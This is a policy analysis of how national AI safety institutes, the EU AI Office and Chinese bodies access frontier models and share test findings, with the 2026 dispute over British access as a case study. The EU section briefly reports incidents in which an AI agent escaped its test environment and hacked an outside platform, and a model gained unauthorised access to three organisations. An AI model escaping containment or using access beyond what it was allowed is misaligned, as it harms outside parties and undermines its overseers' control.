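- Consent before onward sharing lets the sender keep some control after it has sent the document.
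- Limits on use would stop a partner from, say, giving another country's test results to its own AI companies.
- A common secure channel saves each pair of institutes from negotiating a new one.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to how information is obtained. Banks must file their reports, so a financial-intelligence unit keeps its sources even when it shares too much, but an AI institute that relies on voluntary access loses them. Limits on use are also harder to enforce for a testing technique than for a bank record. An institute can delete a file, but its staff will remember a clever way to prompt a model and may use it in their next test. The precedent therefore addresses some of governments' concerns about one another, but the developer's consent requires a separate agreement.

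### What a clause for AI institutes would contain

A sharing clause for two institutes could be short enough to add to an existing memorandum. It would settle the following points.

1. The information: the clause lists what each institute will offer, such as scores, test conditions and a description of serious failures. It excludes model weights and a developer's technical secrets.
2. The developer's consent: each institute asks for it in its access agreement, before testing begins, and names the partners that may receive results.
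3. Permitted use: the recipient may assess risks to its own country and check the test. It may not use the material to build models or help a competitor, and it needs further consent to use it in enforcing a law.
4. Onward sharing: the recipient asks the sender in writing before it passes anything on, even to another agency of its own government. The sender answers within a fixed time, for example five working days, and silence counts as a refusal.
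5. Handling: only named staff may open the material, through an agreed secure channel. They keep a record of who has read it and delete it by a set date.
6. Release of the model: on that day the sender reviews what it has withheld and tells the partner what it can now share.
7. Leaks: the recipient reports any leak to the sender within a day, and the sender may suspend further exchanges.

The second point is the most important because the other six are irrelevant if the contract with the developer forbids sharing. A contract that allows sharing with a named partner also means the institutes do not have to ask permission in the middle of a two-week test. The developer could still limit its consent to certain subjects or to results above a certain level of danger.

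In the power-station example, the developer's agreement would name the Canadian institute as a permitted recipient. The British institute could then send it the score and the test conditions through a Five Eyes channel before the model's release. Canadian staff could check the method and brief the officials the agreement allows them to tell. They would have to ask the British institute before warning a Canadian power company, and the British institute might have to ask the developer. Five working days would be too slow if the danger were immediate, so the clause would need a separate, faster rule for urgent warnings.

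EU members would also have to ensure that such a clause complies with the confidentiality duties in EU law. Since a memorandum usually has no legal force, the sender's main remedy for a breach would be to stop sharing information.

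## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

A sharing clause can help Britain only if one of the two institutes can test the model, and in 2026 the British institute's access became uncertain. Between May and September the US government arranged to see American companies' most powerful models early, temporarily cut foreigners off from two of them, and asked companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Official documents record the American measures of May and June, but the evidence for September and October is mostly press reports that quote unnamed officials.

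| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Official announcement |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on early government access to powerful models | Official order and fact sheet |
| 12 June | The commerce secretary suspends foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Official letter, quoted in a published analysis |
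| July | The United States lifts the restriction on Fable 5 | Press report |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a prior UK AISI test | Company documents for the release; press report for the missing test, which the institute's director acknowledged |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request to OpenAI and Anthropic | Unnamed officials; a British official confirmed the report the next day |
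| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has dropped the request | Press report |

### From voluntary tests to an export ban

Axios described CAISI's May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had wanted to beat China through rapid innovation without guardrails. A day before CAISI announced them, reports emerged that the White House was considering making developers clear new models with the government before release.

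The order that Trump signed on 2 June did not go that far. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring models' hacking abilities. They would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, developers would help the government decide whether a model under development crosses the threshold, and would give access to models that do. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a passage ruling out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House's official fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence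 Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasises protecting government computer systems.

For other countries, the order of access matters most. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, points out that the US government would see a covered model before any other "trusted partner". Because the threshold is classified, British officials cannot predict which models the rule will cover.

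On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid the difficulty of complying.

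RUSI attributes the directive to concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. The United States lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The date it eased the controls on Mythos 5 is less clear, but some foreign access had resumed by September, when the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing that model.

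The US government also influenced releases without issuing orders. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI planned a limited rollout, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

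In early August, officials met technology leaders to finalise a process for reviewing models before release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that the process would cover only closed models and that the White House might never publish the details.

That month, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the journalist Paul Sandle that the institute could still test almost every frontier model before release. This access rested on voluntary agreements, and Narayan said the government would consider regulation if it seemed likely to help.

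### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations had. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described it more narrowly as a first for Anthropic's models. The decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

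The institute could still test Fable 5.1 once it was public. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the same model with additional safeguards against certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. These are the subjects in which the institute most needs to test a version without safeguards.

On 24 September, Politico reported the request, which came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, but Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report and the responses to it. Kelly (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before the report.

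The known dates don't support some later accounts that treat the request as the cause of the Mythos 5.1 decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) put the events in the same order. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, and Kommersant dates the American decision to late September.

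The US government may have made an earlier request in private. A senior American official told Politico that having the US review models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic also wrote at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners, which suggests that Washington had some say in who received the model. However, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time. This makes a general ban on British testing unlikely, although a rule that the US goes first could still have applied if US agencies had already finished with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic may also have acted on its own out of caution, because it had been the target of an export directive in June. It has not explained the decision publicly.

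The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. According to Butcher's summary, the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days matches the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House must have made the request before the first report and may have dropped it before the second, so outsiders cannot say exactly how long it applied.

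### What the institute has tested since October

The evidence that UK AISI regained access is good for Anthropic's next major model and weaker for OpenAI's. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card published two days after the release, has a section on testing by UK AISI, so the institute almost certainly had the model before its release. But a system card can report a test without showing how long the testers had or what terms they had to accept.

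OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the British institute (AISI) published its test results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model had to find its own way into Zero Energy, a mock company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. It succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute ran the tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI had given it much greater access than the public has. But the results came out two weeks after the release, so they do not show that this access began before the release.

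Early access gave OpenAI time to respond to another tester's findings. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before its release, and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It reported that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was not about to receive the weaker version. But OpenAI might not have had time to respond if the test had started in the final week before release.

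### The argument over national control

The American official's explanation to Politico began with "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported a practical reason, which was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it gave partners the models. This argument is serious because a model that can break into a well-designed company network may also find flaws in government systems, and a version without safeguards could leak from any organisation that holds it. The people who have to repair those systems have good reason to want the results first.

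But the argument supports a head start more than an indefinite delay. Britain has its own systems to repair, and if the American review lasts until release day, British defenders will start work at the same time as criminals who buy a subscription. Delay also hampers the testing itself. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

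Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called the decision "just the start of what is to come". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. According to Kommersant, Trump has similarly said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

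This exaggerates the institute's powers. UK AISI cannot block a release, and the Network cannot demand access to a model. UK AISI's findings could still matter politically. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and in September he presided over the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Butcher describes as industry self-regulation. An American official could reasonably expect a worrying British test result to be used as an argument for rules that Washington opposes.

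Preston Byrne, a lawyer who commented from the American side, blamed a different British policy, the regulation of online speech. He suggested that Britain might receive American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". The institute has nothing to do with the speech rules, but those rules have already delayed the wider technology agreement between the two countries, and access to models could become another bargaining chip.

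The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with the company, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". This is true of cyberattacks, since someone anywhere can use an American model to attack a British hospital. Britain therefore needs to know what the model can do, but CAISI could share that information without a British test. The reasons for a second test are that CAISI has no published duty to pass on its findings, and that the two institutes' hacking tests gave different results in 2024.

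Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, went further. He wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. A British law requiring a test before a model could be sold in Britain would strengthen the institute against a reluctant developer, though the developer could launch elsewhere first. The law would help much less if the US government blocked access. Under the June directive, Anthropic could not have given British testers access whatever British law required, and it could have complied with both governments only by keeping the model off the British market.

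The voluntary system is also difficult for the companies. RUSI argues that without a shared standard for access, each developer must negotiate with its government alone, and a company already in dispute with Washington has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request. A common standard would, in RUSI's view, make this pressure easier to resist, but it would not remove it.

### What a standing access agreement would settle

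In September, no published rule, including the UK–US memoranda, settled which country's institute got access first, how long the other could be made to wait, or what counted as a good reason for denying it access. A standing agreement between UK AISI, CAISI and each developer could settle these points before the next launch. The table gives one possible version, with illustrative time periods.

| Point | Possible rule | Effect of an American export control |
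|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer tells both institutes at least 30 days before a planned release | The date could probably still be shared, but perhaps not technical details |
| Order of testing | CAISI starts first, and UK AISI starts five working days later even if CAISI has not finished | Washington can stop the British test |
| Version | Both institutes receive the same version, with safeguards reduced or removed | Washington can withhold any version |
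| Grounds for refusal | Only reasons on an agreed list, such as an unrepaired flaw in government systems, given in writing | Washington can act for reasons outside the list |
| Review | A refusal ends after ten days unless senior officials renew it after hearing the British case | The control lasts until Washington lifts it |
| Fallback | CAISI runs British tests on the model and sends back the results | This could continue unless Washington also restricts the results |

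The length of the American head start matters when testing time is as short as the 22 days SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. If American agencies had kept the model to themselves for the first two weeks, UK AISI would have had eight days, barely enough for its standard tier of testing and too little for the elevated tier. With a head start of five working days, UK AISI would have begun on 2 November and had 15 days. The institutes could use the overlap to compare early results and look for faults in each other's tests.

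The list of grounds would exclude reasons such as a dispute over online speech. A written refusal would also give the British government something specific to answer, whereas in September it had to respond to an unpublished request, apparently by lobbying in private. The agreement should not let either institute delay a launch, because developers would be much less willing to sign if a slow test could hold up their product.

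An agreement of this kind cannot bind the US government if it decides to use its export powers. The June directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so British testers could not have avoided it by working in an American office or on secondment to CAISI. The US government could promise in advance to exempt named UK AISI staff from future controls, but it could later withdraw the exemption.

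The fallback is worth including because, under a directive like the one in June, UK AISI could give CAISI its test tasks and American staff could run them without any foreigner having access to the model. Britain would have to reveal private tasks to another government and trust its partner to try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. It would still need permission to receive the results, but it would learn more than it could from a public version with the safeguards on.

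The agreement would have some value even though Washington could override it. An official who wanted to exclude the British would have to break a written commitment or issue a formal directive, and both are harder to do quietly than making a request. The United States should lose little by signing if its aim is the one its official gave to Politico, since the agreement guarantees that American agencies go first. A refusal to sign even on those terms would suggest that the real objection is to foreign testing itself.

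## The EU AI Office and its legal powers

In September 2026 Britain had to lobby for access to American models because no British law entitled its institute to test them. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has that right under the AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the Office enforces it. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and has stricter rules for those powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Developers of these riskier models must assess and reduce the risks, and the Office can demand evidence that they have done so.

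### From a letter to a test

The Office normally starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the technical documentation that the Act already requires, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a formal request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must reply and may do so through its lawyers, but it remains responsible for what they send.

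Testing comes under the European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives two grounds for an evaluation:

- the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying; or
- the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

In either case the Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and must again give reasons and set a deadline.

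This power is for investigations and does not entitle the Office to test every model routinely before launch. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but officials would still need one of the two grounds. The UK AISI needs no such grounds when its voluntary agreements work.

Once the Office has grounds, however, it can ask for extensive access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lists the model's weights, the computers that host it and every kind of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging of the testers' activity, which would keep the test questions secret.

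Office staff can run the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. It may find them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or take them directly from the scientific panel. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. If the Commission wanted help from another institute in the Network, it would have to consider that institute's testing agreements with AI companies.

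### What follows a refusal

A developer that refuses to provide information or access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 percent would be €300 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. A fine might therefore come long after the launch, and no one would learn from it what the model can do.

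If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can order a developer to keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers give the Commission much less leverage over a company that does not plan to offer the model in Europe.

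### The powers in use

The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests covered security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The Office had begun enforcement with a team of 36, about one person per recipient.

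Two of the recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office asked about two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. If it also finds the formal answers insufficient, it will have the first of the two grounds for an evaluation.

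The Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December. If it tries to act on the summer's incidents, it may face a legal challenge, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act just before enforcement began, but left Articles 78, 91 and 92 unchanged. It mainly simplifies the Act's requirements and postpones its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also expands the Office's role in supervising AI systems that a company has built on its own model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, officials can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and impose daily penalties. They may use the information they collect under these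 new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, a restriction that matters for cooperation.

### What the Office may tell an institute outside the EU

Confidentiality rules apply to everything the Office learns from a developer. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it.

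Two paragraphs leave some room for cooperation. Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. It does not create a new right to share information, so officials would need a legal basis elsewhere. Paragraph 5 allows the Commission to give confidential information to "regulatory authorities" in other countries, where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. The EU must also have a confidentiality arrangement with the country.

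The word "regulatory" is a problem for the Network because most of its institutes only advise. A lawyer could argue that the word covers any public body with an official role in AI safety, but the Office would take a risk by sending a developer's secrets abroad on that basis.

Suppose the Office tests an American company's model under Article 92 and finds that, with its safeguards off, the model can break into the control software of water-treatment plants. Plants in Japan use the same software, so the Office wants to tell Japan's AI Safety Institute, which Japan set up without regulatory powers. Officials would have to separate what they know into parts, because each part has a different legal status.

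| Material | Main obstacle | Possible basis for sending it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning about the type of software at risk | Attackers could use it if it leaked | Ordinary cooperation, with paragraph 4 preserving any existing right to warn | Secure channel until operators have repaired the flaw |
| The Office's own test tasks | Attackers could use them too | Ordinary cooperation, since the tasks do not belong to the developer | Remove the prompts that make the attack work |
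| Scores and logs | They may reveal the developer's secrets | The developer's consent, or paragraph 5 | Named readers, no onward sharing, a deletion date |
| The developer's documents, code or weights | Trade secrets | Consent, or paragraph 5 if Japan really needs them | Keep them in Brussels unless there is no alternative |

The Office could probably send the warning quickly if it left out anything the developer told it in confidence. Such a warning may be enough for Japanese officials to alert the water companies, but they might hesitate to order expensive repairs based on a finding they could not check.

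The Office would do best to ask for the developer's consent before sending the scores and logs. Consent would address the need to protect the company's trade secrets, though the Office would still have to consider public security. The British institute can ask for consent in its testing agreement, before anyone knows the results. A company already under EU investigation has less reason to agree.

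If the developer refused, officials would turn to paragraph 5 and check whether the EU and Japan had a suitable confidentiality arrangement that covered this kind of information. If the Japanese institute did not count as a regulatory authority, officials might be able to send the logs to a Japanese ministry that did. The ministry would then need permission to pass them on to the institute, whose staff are best able to understand them.

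An outside expert who ran the test could not avoid these steps by calling a colleague in Tokyo, because appointed experts must keep the same secrets. If the Office had found the problem by inspecting a chatbot under its new powers, it would also have to argue that protecting Japanese waterworks was a purpose of the AI Act.

The developer could also delay the process by claiming that the logs were full of trade secrets. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that companies could make such claims with little evidence and leave the authorities to dispute each document. The Commission's 2026 rules partly address this by letting officials demand a justification for each document and treat it as non-confidential if the company does not provide one. To disclose a document against the company's wishes, the Commission must allow a week for objections and then wait at least another week after giving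 notice of its decision. But these rules cover only documents obtained for proceedings that could lead to a fine. Even if the Office could use the same procedure for the logs, the wait could leave a water plant exposed for two weeks or more.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is separate from the AI Office and cannot use Articles 91 or 92. The EU had to negotiate when ENISA wanted to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws.

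Anthropic presented the first version of Mythos in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations. The UK AISI was among the early testers, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered ENISA access around the end of that month.

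The two sides then had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about how to keep the model secure on the European side and how much access the company would have to EU systems. In June, a US export directive temporarily cut off foreign users.

According to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Selected partners had received that version three months earlier. Anthropic had already released its successor, Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not have access to it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence.

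Voluntary access can be faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The two cases suggest that when an agency has no legal powers, its access depends on each company's willingness and on the export rules of that company's government. But ENISA received both models after their first release, so neither case involved pre-release testing.

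The AI Office might not have been able to obtain Mythos 5 any faster. Its enforcement powers began two months into the negotiations, and the Commission has not said whether they influenced Anthropic. The Office would have needed grounds for an evaluation, and EU law could not have cancelled the US directive. The Act's duties also apply to models on the EU market, and Anthropic never released Mythos 5 to the general public. If a company offers a powerful model only to a few American organisations, the Office may have no right to demand it, even though European governments would want to know what it can do.

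The Commission is still pursuing negotiated access. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reported that the Commission's July plan relied on such access to American models. The Commission is also working with ENISA on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. If the platform satisfies developers, the EU should not have to negotiate security arrangements from scratch for each new model.

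### A regulator in a network of advisers

The Office's legal right of access could also help its partners. If an American company refused to answer questions from Japan's institute, the institute could explain its concerns to the Office. The Office could then demand documents from the company, and Japan would benefit if the company fixed the problem. However, the Office might not be allowed to tell Japan what it had learned. Its partners would then be giving it more information than they received, which would make repeated exchanges harder to sustain.

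The other concern is that developers will share less with any institute that passes its findings to a regulator. Suppose the UK AISI finds a dangerous ability in a model before its release and tells the whole Network. Most members would treat the finding as a warning, but the AI Office could also use it as a reason to send a formal request or open an evaluation. A developer that expected this might insist on a contract that forbids the UK AISI from sharing results with the Network. Canada and Japan would then not receive the information either.

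There is little direct evidence of how much this worries developers. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission voluntary access to a model with strong hacking abilities in May 2026, so closeness to a regulator does not deter every company. Developers of the most powerful models must also give the Office their own risk assessments on request. A partner's finding would often add little to these assessments, but it would matter a great deal if it contradicted them, and a developer would have the most reason to keep it from the Office in that case.

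Members could leave the Office out of their most sensitive exchanges. The Network's opt-in way of working allows this, and Thurnherr's scheme for sorting information would need only one more category of recipient. But the EU would then miss warnings about models its citizens use. France, which has its own seat, might also hold results it could not show to the Commission.

A less drastic option would be for the Office to promise not to use a partner's report as evidence against a developer, while remaining free to question the developer itself under Article 91. This would protect the report, but the developer would still face any investigation the report prompted. The Office could reduce this problem by separating the staff who receive foreign results from those who enforce the law, although that is difficult with a team of 36.

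Members could instead wait to share a result until the developer had reported it to the Office. Companies must already do this in some cases, because the EU sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The developer would then have little reason to object, because the Office would learn nothing important from the partner. The rule would not help with dangerous test results that the developer had no duty to report, so the institutes would still need to limit how those results could be used. They would also need an exception for immediate danger, because no regulator could responsibly promise to ignore a warning of an imminent attack on a water supply. Developers should see that exception in writing before they hand over a model.

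## China's place outside the network

China is not a member of the Network, so its ten members have no agreed way to exchange findings with the Chinese bodies that test AI models. Chinese companies make some of the leading open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed after its release.

### Who does the work in China

In November 2024, Adan and colleagues wrote that China had no official national AI safety institute, although several Chinese institutions did similar work. The China AI Safety and Development Association existed by July 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that it convened a session at the World AI Conference, where Chinese companies updated their voluntary safety commitments.

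Despite its name, the association may not be a counterpart to the British or American institute. Convening companies is different from testing models, and it is unclear who the association's members are, whether it runs tests and whether it can speak for the government. Other bodies have a clearer record.

| Body | Status | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Government regulator | Requires many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release |
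| TC260 | National standards committee | Writes safety standards and guidance on AI emergencies |
| CNCERT | National computer emergency team | Published a national AI safety framework with TC260 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank inside the industry ministry | Tests models on its own platform, Fangsheng |
| AI Industry Alliance | State-backed industry group | Oversaw the safety commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024 |
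| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research laboratory | Builds public safety tests; wrote a framework for extreme risks with Concordia AI, a social enterprise |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Research institute | Co-leads international reports on AI governance |

Unlike the UK AISI, the CAC can require an assessment before a model is released. A company has to show, for example, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. A British official would therefore learn little from a Chinese approval about whether a model can break into a company's network.

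CAICT's work is closer to that of the Network's members. In November 2025 it reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code.

Suppose the UK AISI finds that a downloadable Chinese model helps beginners write working malware. CAICT probably has the staff to repeat the test, the CAC regulates the developer, and CNCERT is the natural body to warn Chinese network operators. The British institute could write to all three, but would not know which could promise to keep the working prompts secret, or which could answer on behalf of the others. Shanghai AI Laboratory might understand the finding best, but its purpose includes supporting the Chinese AI industry, which would make it an awkward recipient of a foreign developer's results.

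Other governments also divide this work. The EU has both the AI Office and ENISA, and several American agencies test models alongside CAISI. But each of the Network's members has one office that foreign partners know to contact first. China could do the same by naming an existing body to receive messages and pass them on.

### What China proposes instead

China has published a Global AI Governance Initiative and an action plan, and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists all three and argues for a framework centred on the United Nations. Beijing-AISI co-led this work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

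A UN framework would give China a seat by right, along with the many developing countries the Network leaves out. China has also been recruiting partners directly. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

The UN's size makes it poorly suited to sharing confidential results. If each recipient had only a 1 percent chance of leaking a document, sharing it with the other 192 UN members would make a leak about 85 percent likely (1 − 0.99¹⁹²), compared with 8.6 percent within the Network. The UN is better suited to agreeing on definitions and published methods, which do not need to be confidential.

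A second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), deals more directly with the daily work of a testing institute. Its contributors want countries to coordinate model evaluations, checks on whether developers keep their safety promises, incident reporting, the governance of agents and open models, and help for countries with less expertise. They also examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

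The first three proposals overlap with what the Network's members say they want. But the report's contributors include companies, universities and foreign experts, and they write that the report does not represent the position of any country. A foreign institute therefore cannot treat it as an offer from the Chinese government.

### The case for a seat

Adan and colleagues argue that no country is immune to autonomous cyberattacks or AI-assisted weapons, and that wider membership would make safety standards more consistent. Chinese officials share at least some of these concerns. The framework by TC260 and CNCERT covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, as well as loss of human control over AI.

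Open-weight models make early contact more valuable. Nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards, so the best time to find a problem is before publication. A Chinese tester is much more likely than a foreign one to have access to a Chinese model then.

Institutes can test a Chinese model after its release without any help from China, so a seat for China in the Network would be useful mainly if it brought advance notice or findings about models that China keeps closed. China would presumably want something similar in return, but the Network cannot offer it because its members have no right to one another's unreleased models or confidential results.

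### The case against a seat

Deliberate misuse of test results by a government is a bigger worry here than an accidental leak. A military cyber unit, for example, could use testers' prompts and tools to bring out a model's hacking ability. Members could make China promise to use the material only for safety, but officials in London would have no good way to check whether the Chinese military had read it. American officials had already raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI when Adan and colleagues wrote.

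Existing members might also share less with one another if China joined. Suppose Japan's institute found a flaw in a model used by the country's electricity companies. It might tell nine partners about the flaw while engineers were still repairing it, but wait until they had finished if a Chinese official were in the meeting. The other members would then get the warning later, even if China never misused anything it learned.

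Chinese institutions have their own reasons to be cautious, because CAISI openly uses the Network to promote American interests. A Chinese developer could fear that its test results would become evidence for new export controls.

These objections are strong enough to make full membership for China a poor first step. It would expose the members' most sensitive exchanges to a rival in return for information that China has not promised to provide. The United States, whose companies make many of the models that other members want to test, might also leave. But the objections hardly apply to material that is already public, and members can cooperate with China on that without admitting it to the network.

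### Smaller forms of cooperation

| Form | What would cross the border | What trust it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Associate membership | Working-group drafts and selected shared resources | Members must trust the Chinese government with everything in those groups |
| Observer status for one Chinese institution | The plans, methods and results of one project | Members must trust the institution's staff and assume that its government may see the material |
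| Exchange between scientists | Research ideas, published methods and perhaps early results | Each side must trust the individuals to stay within agreed subjects |
| Shared incident definitions | Terms, examples and levels of severity | Almost none, because the text can be public |
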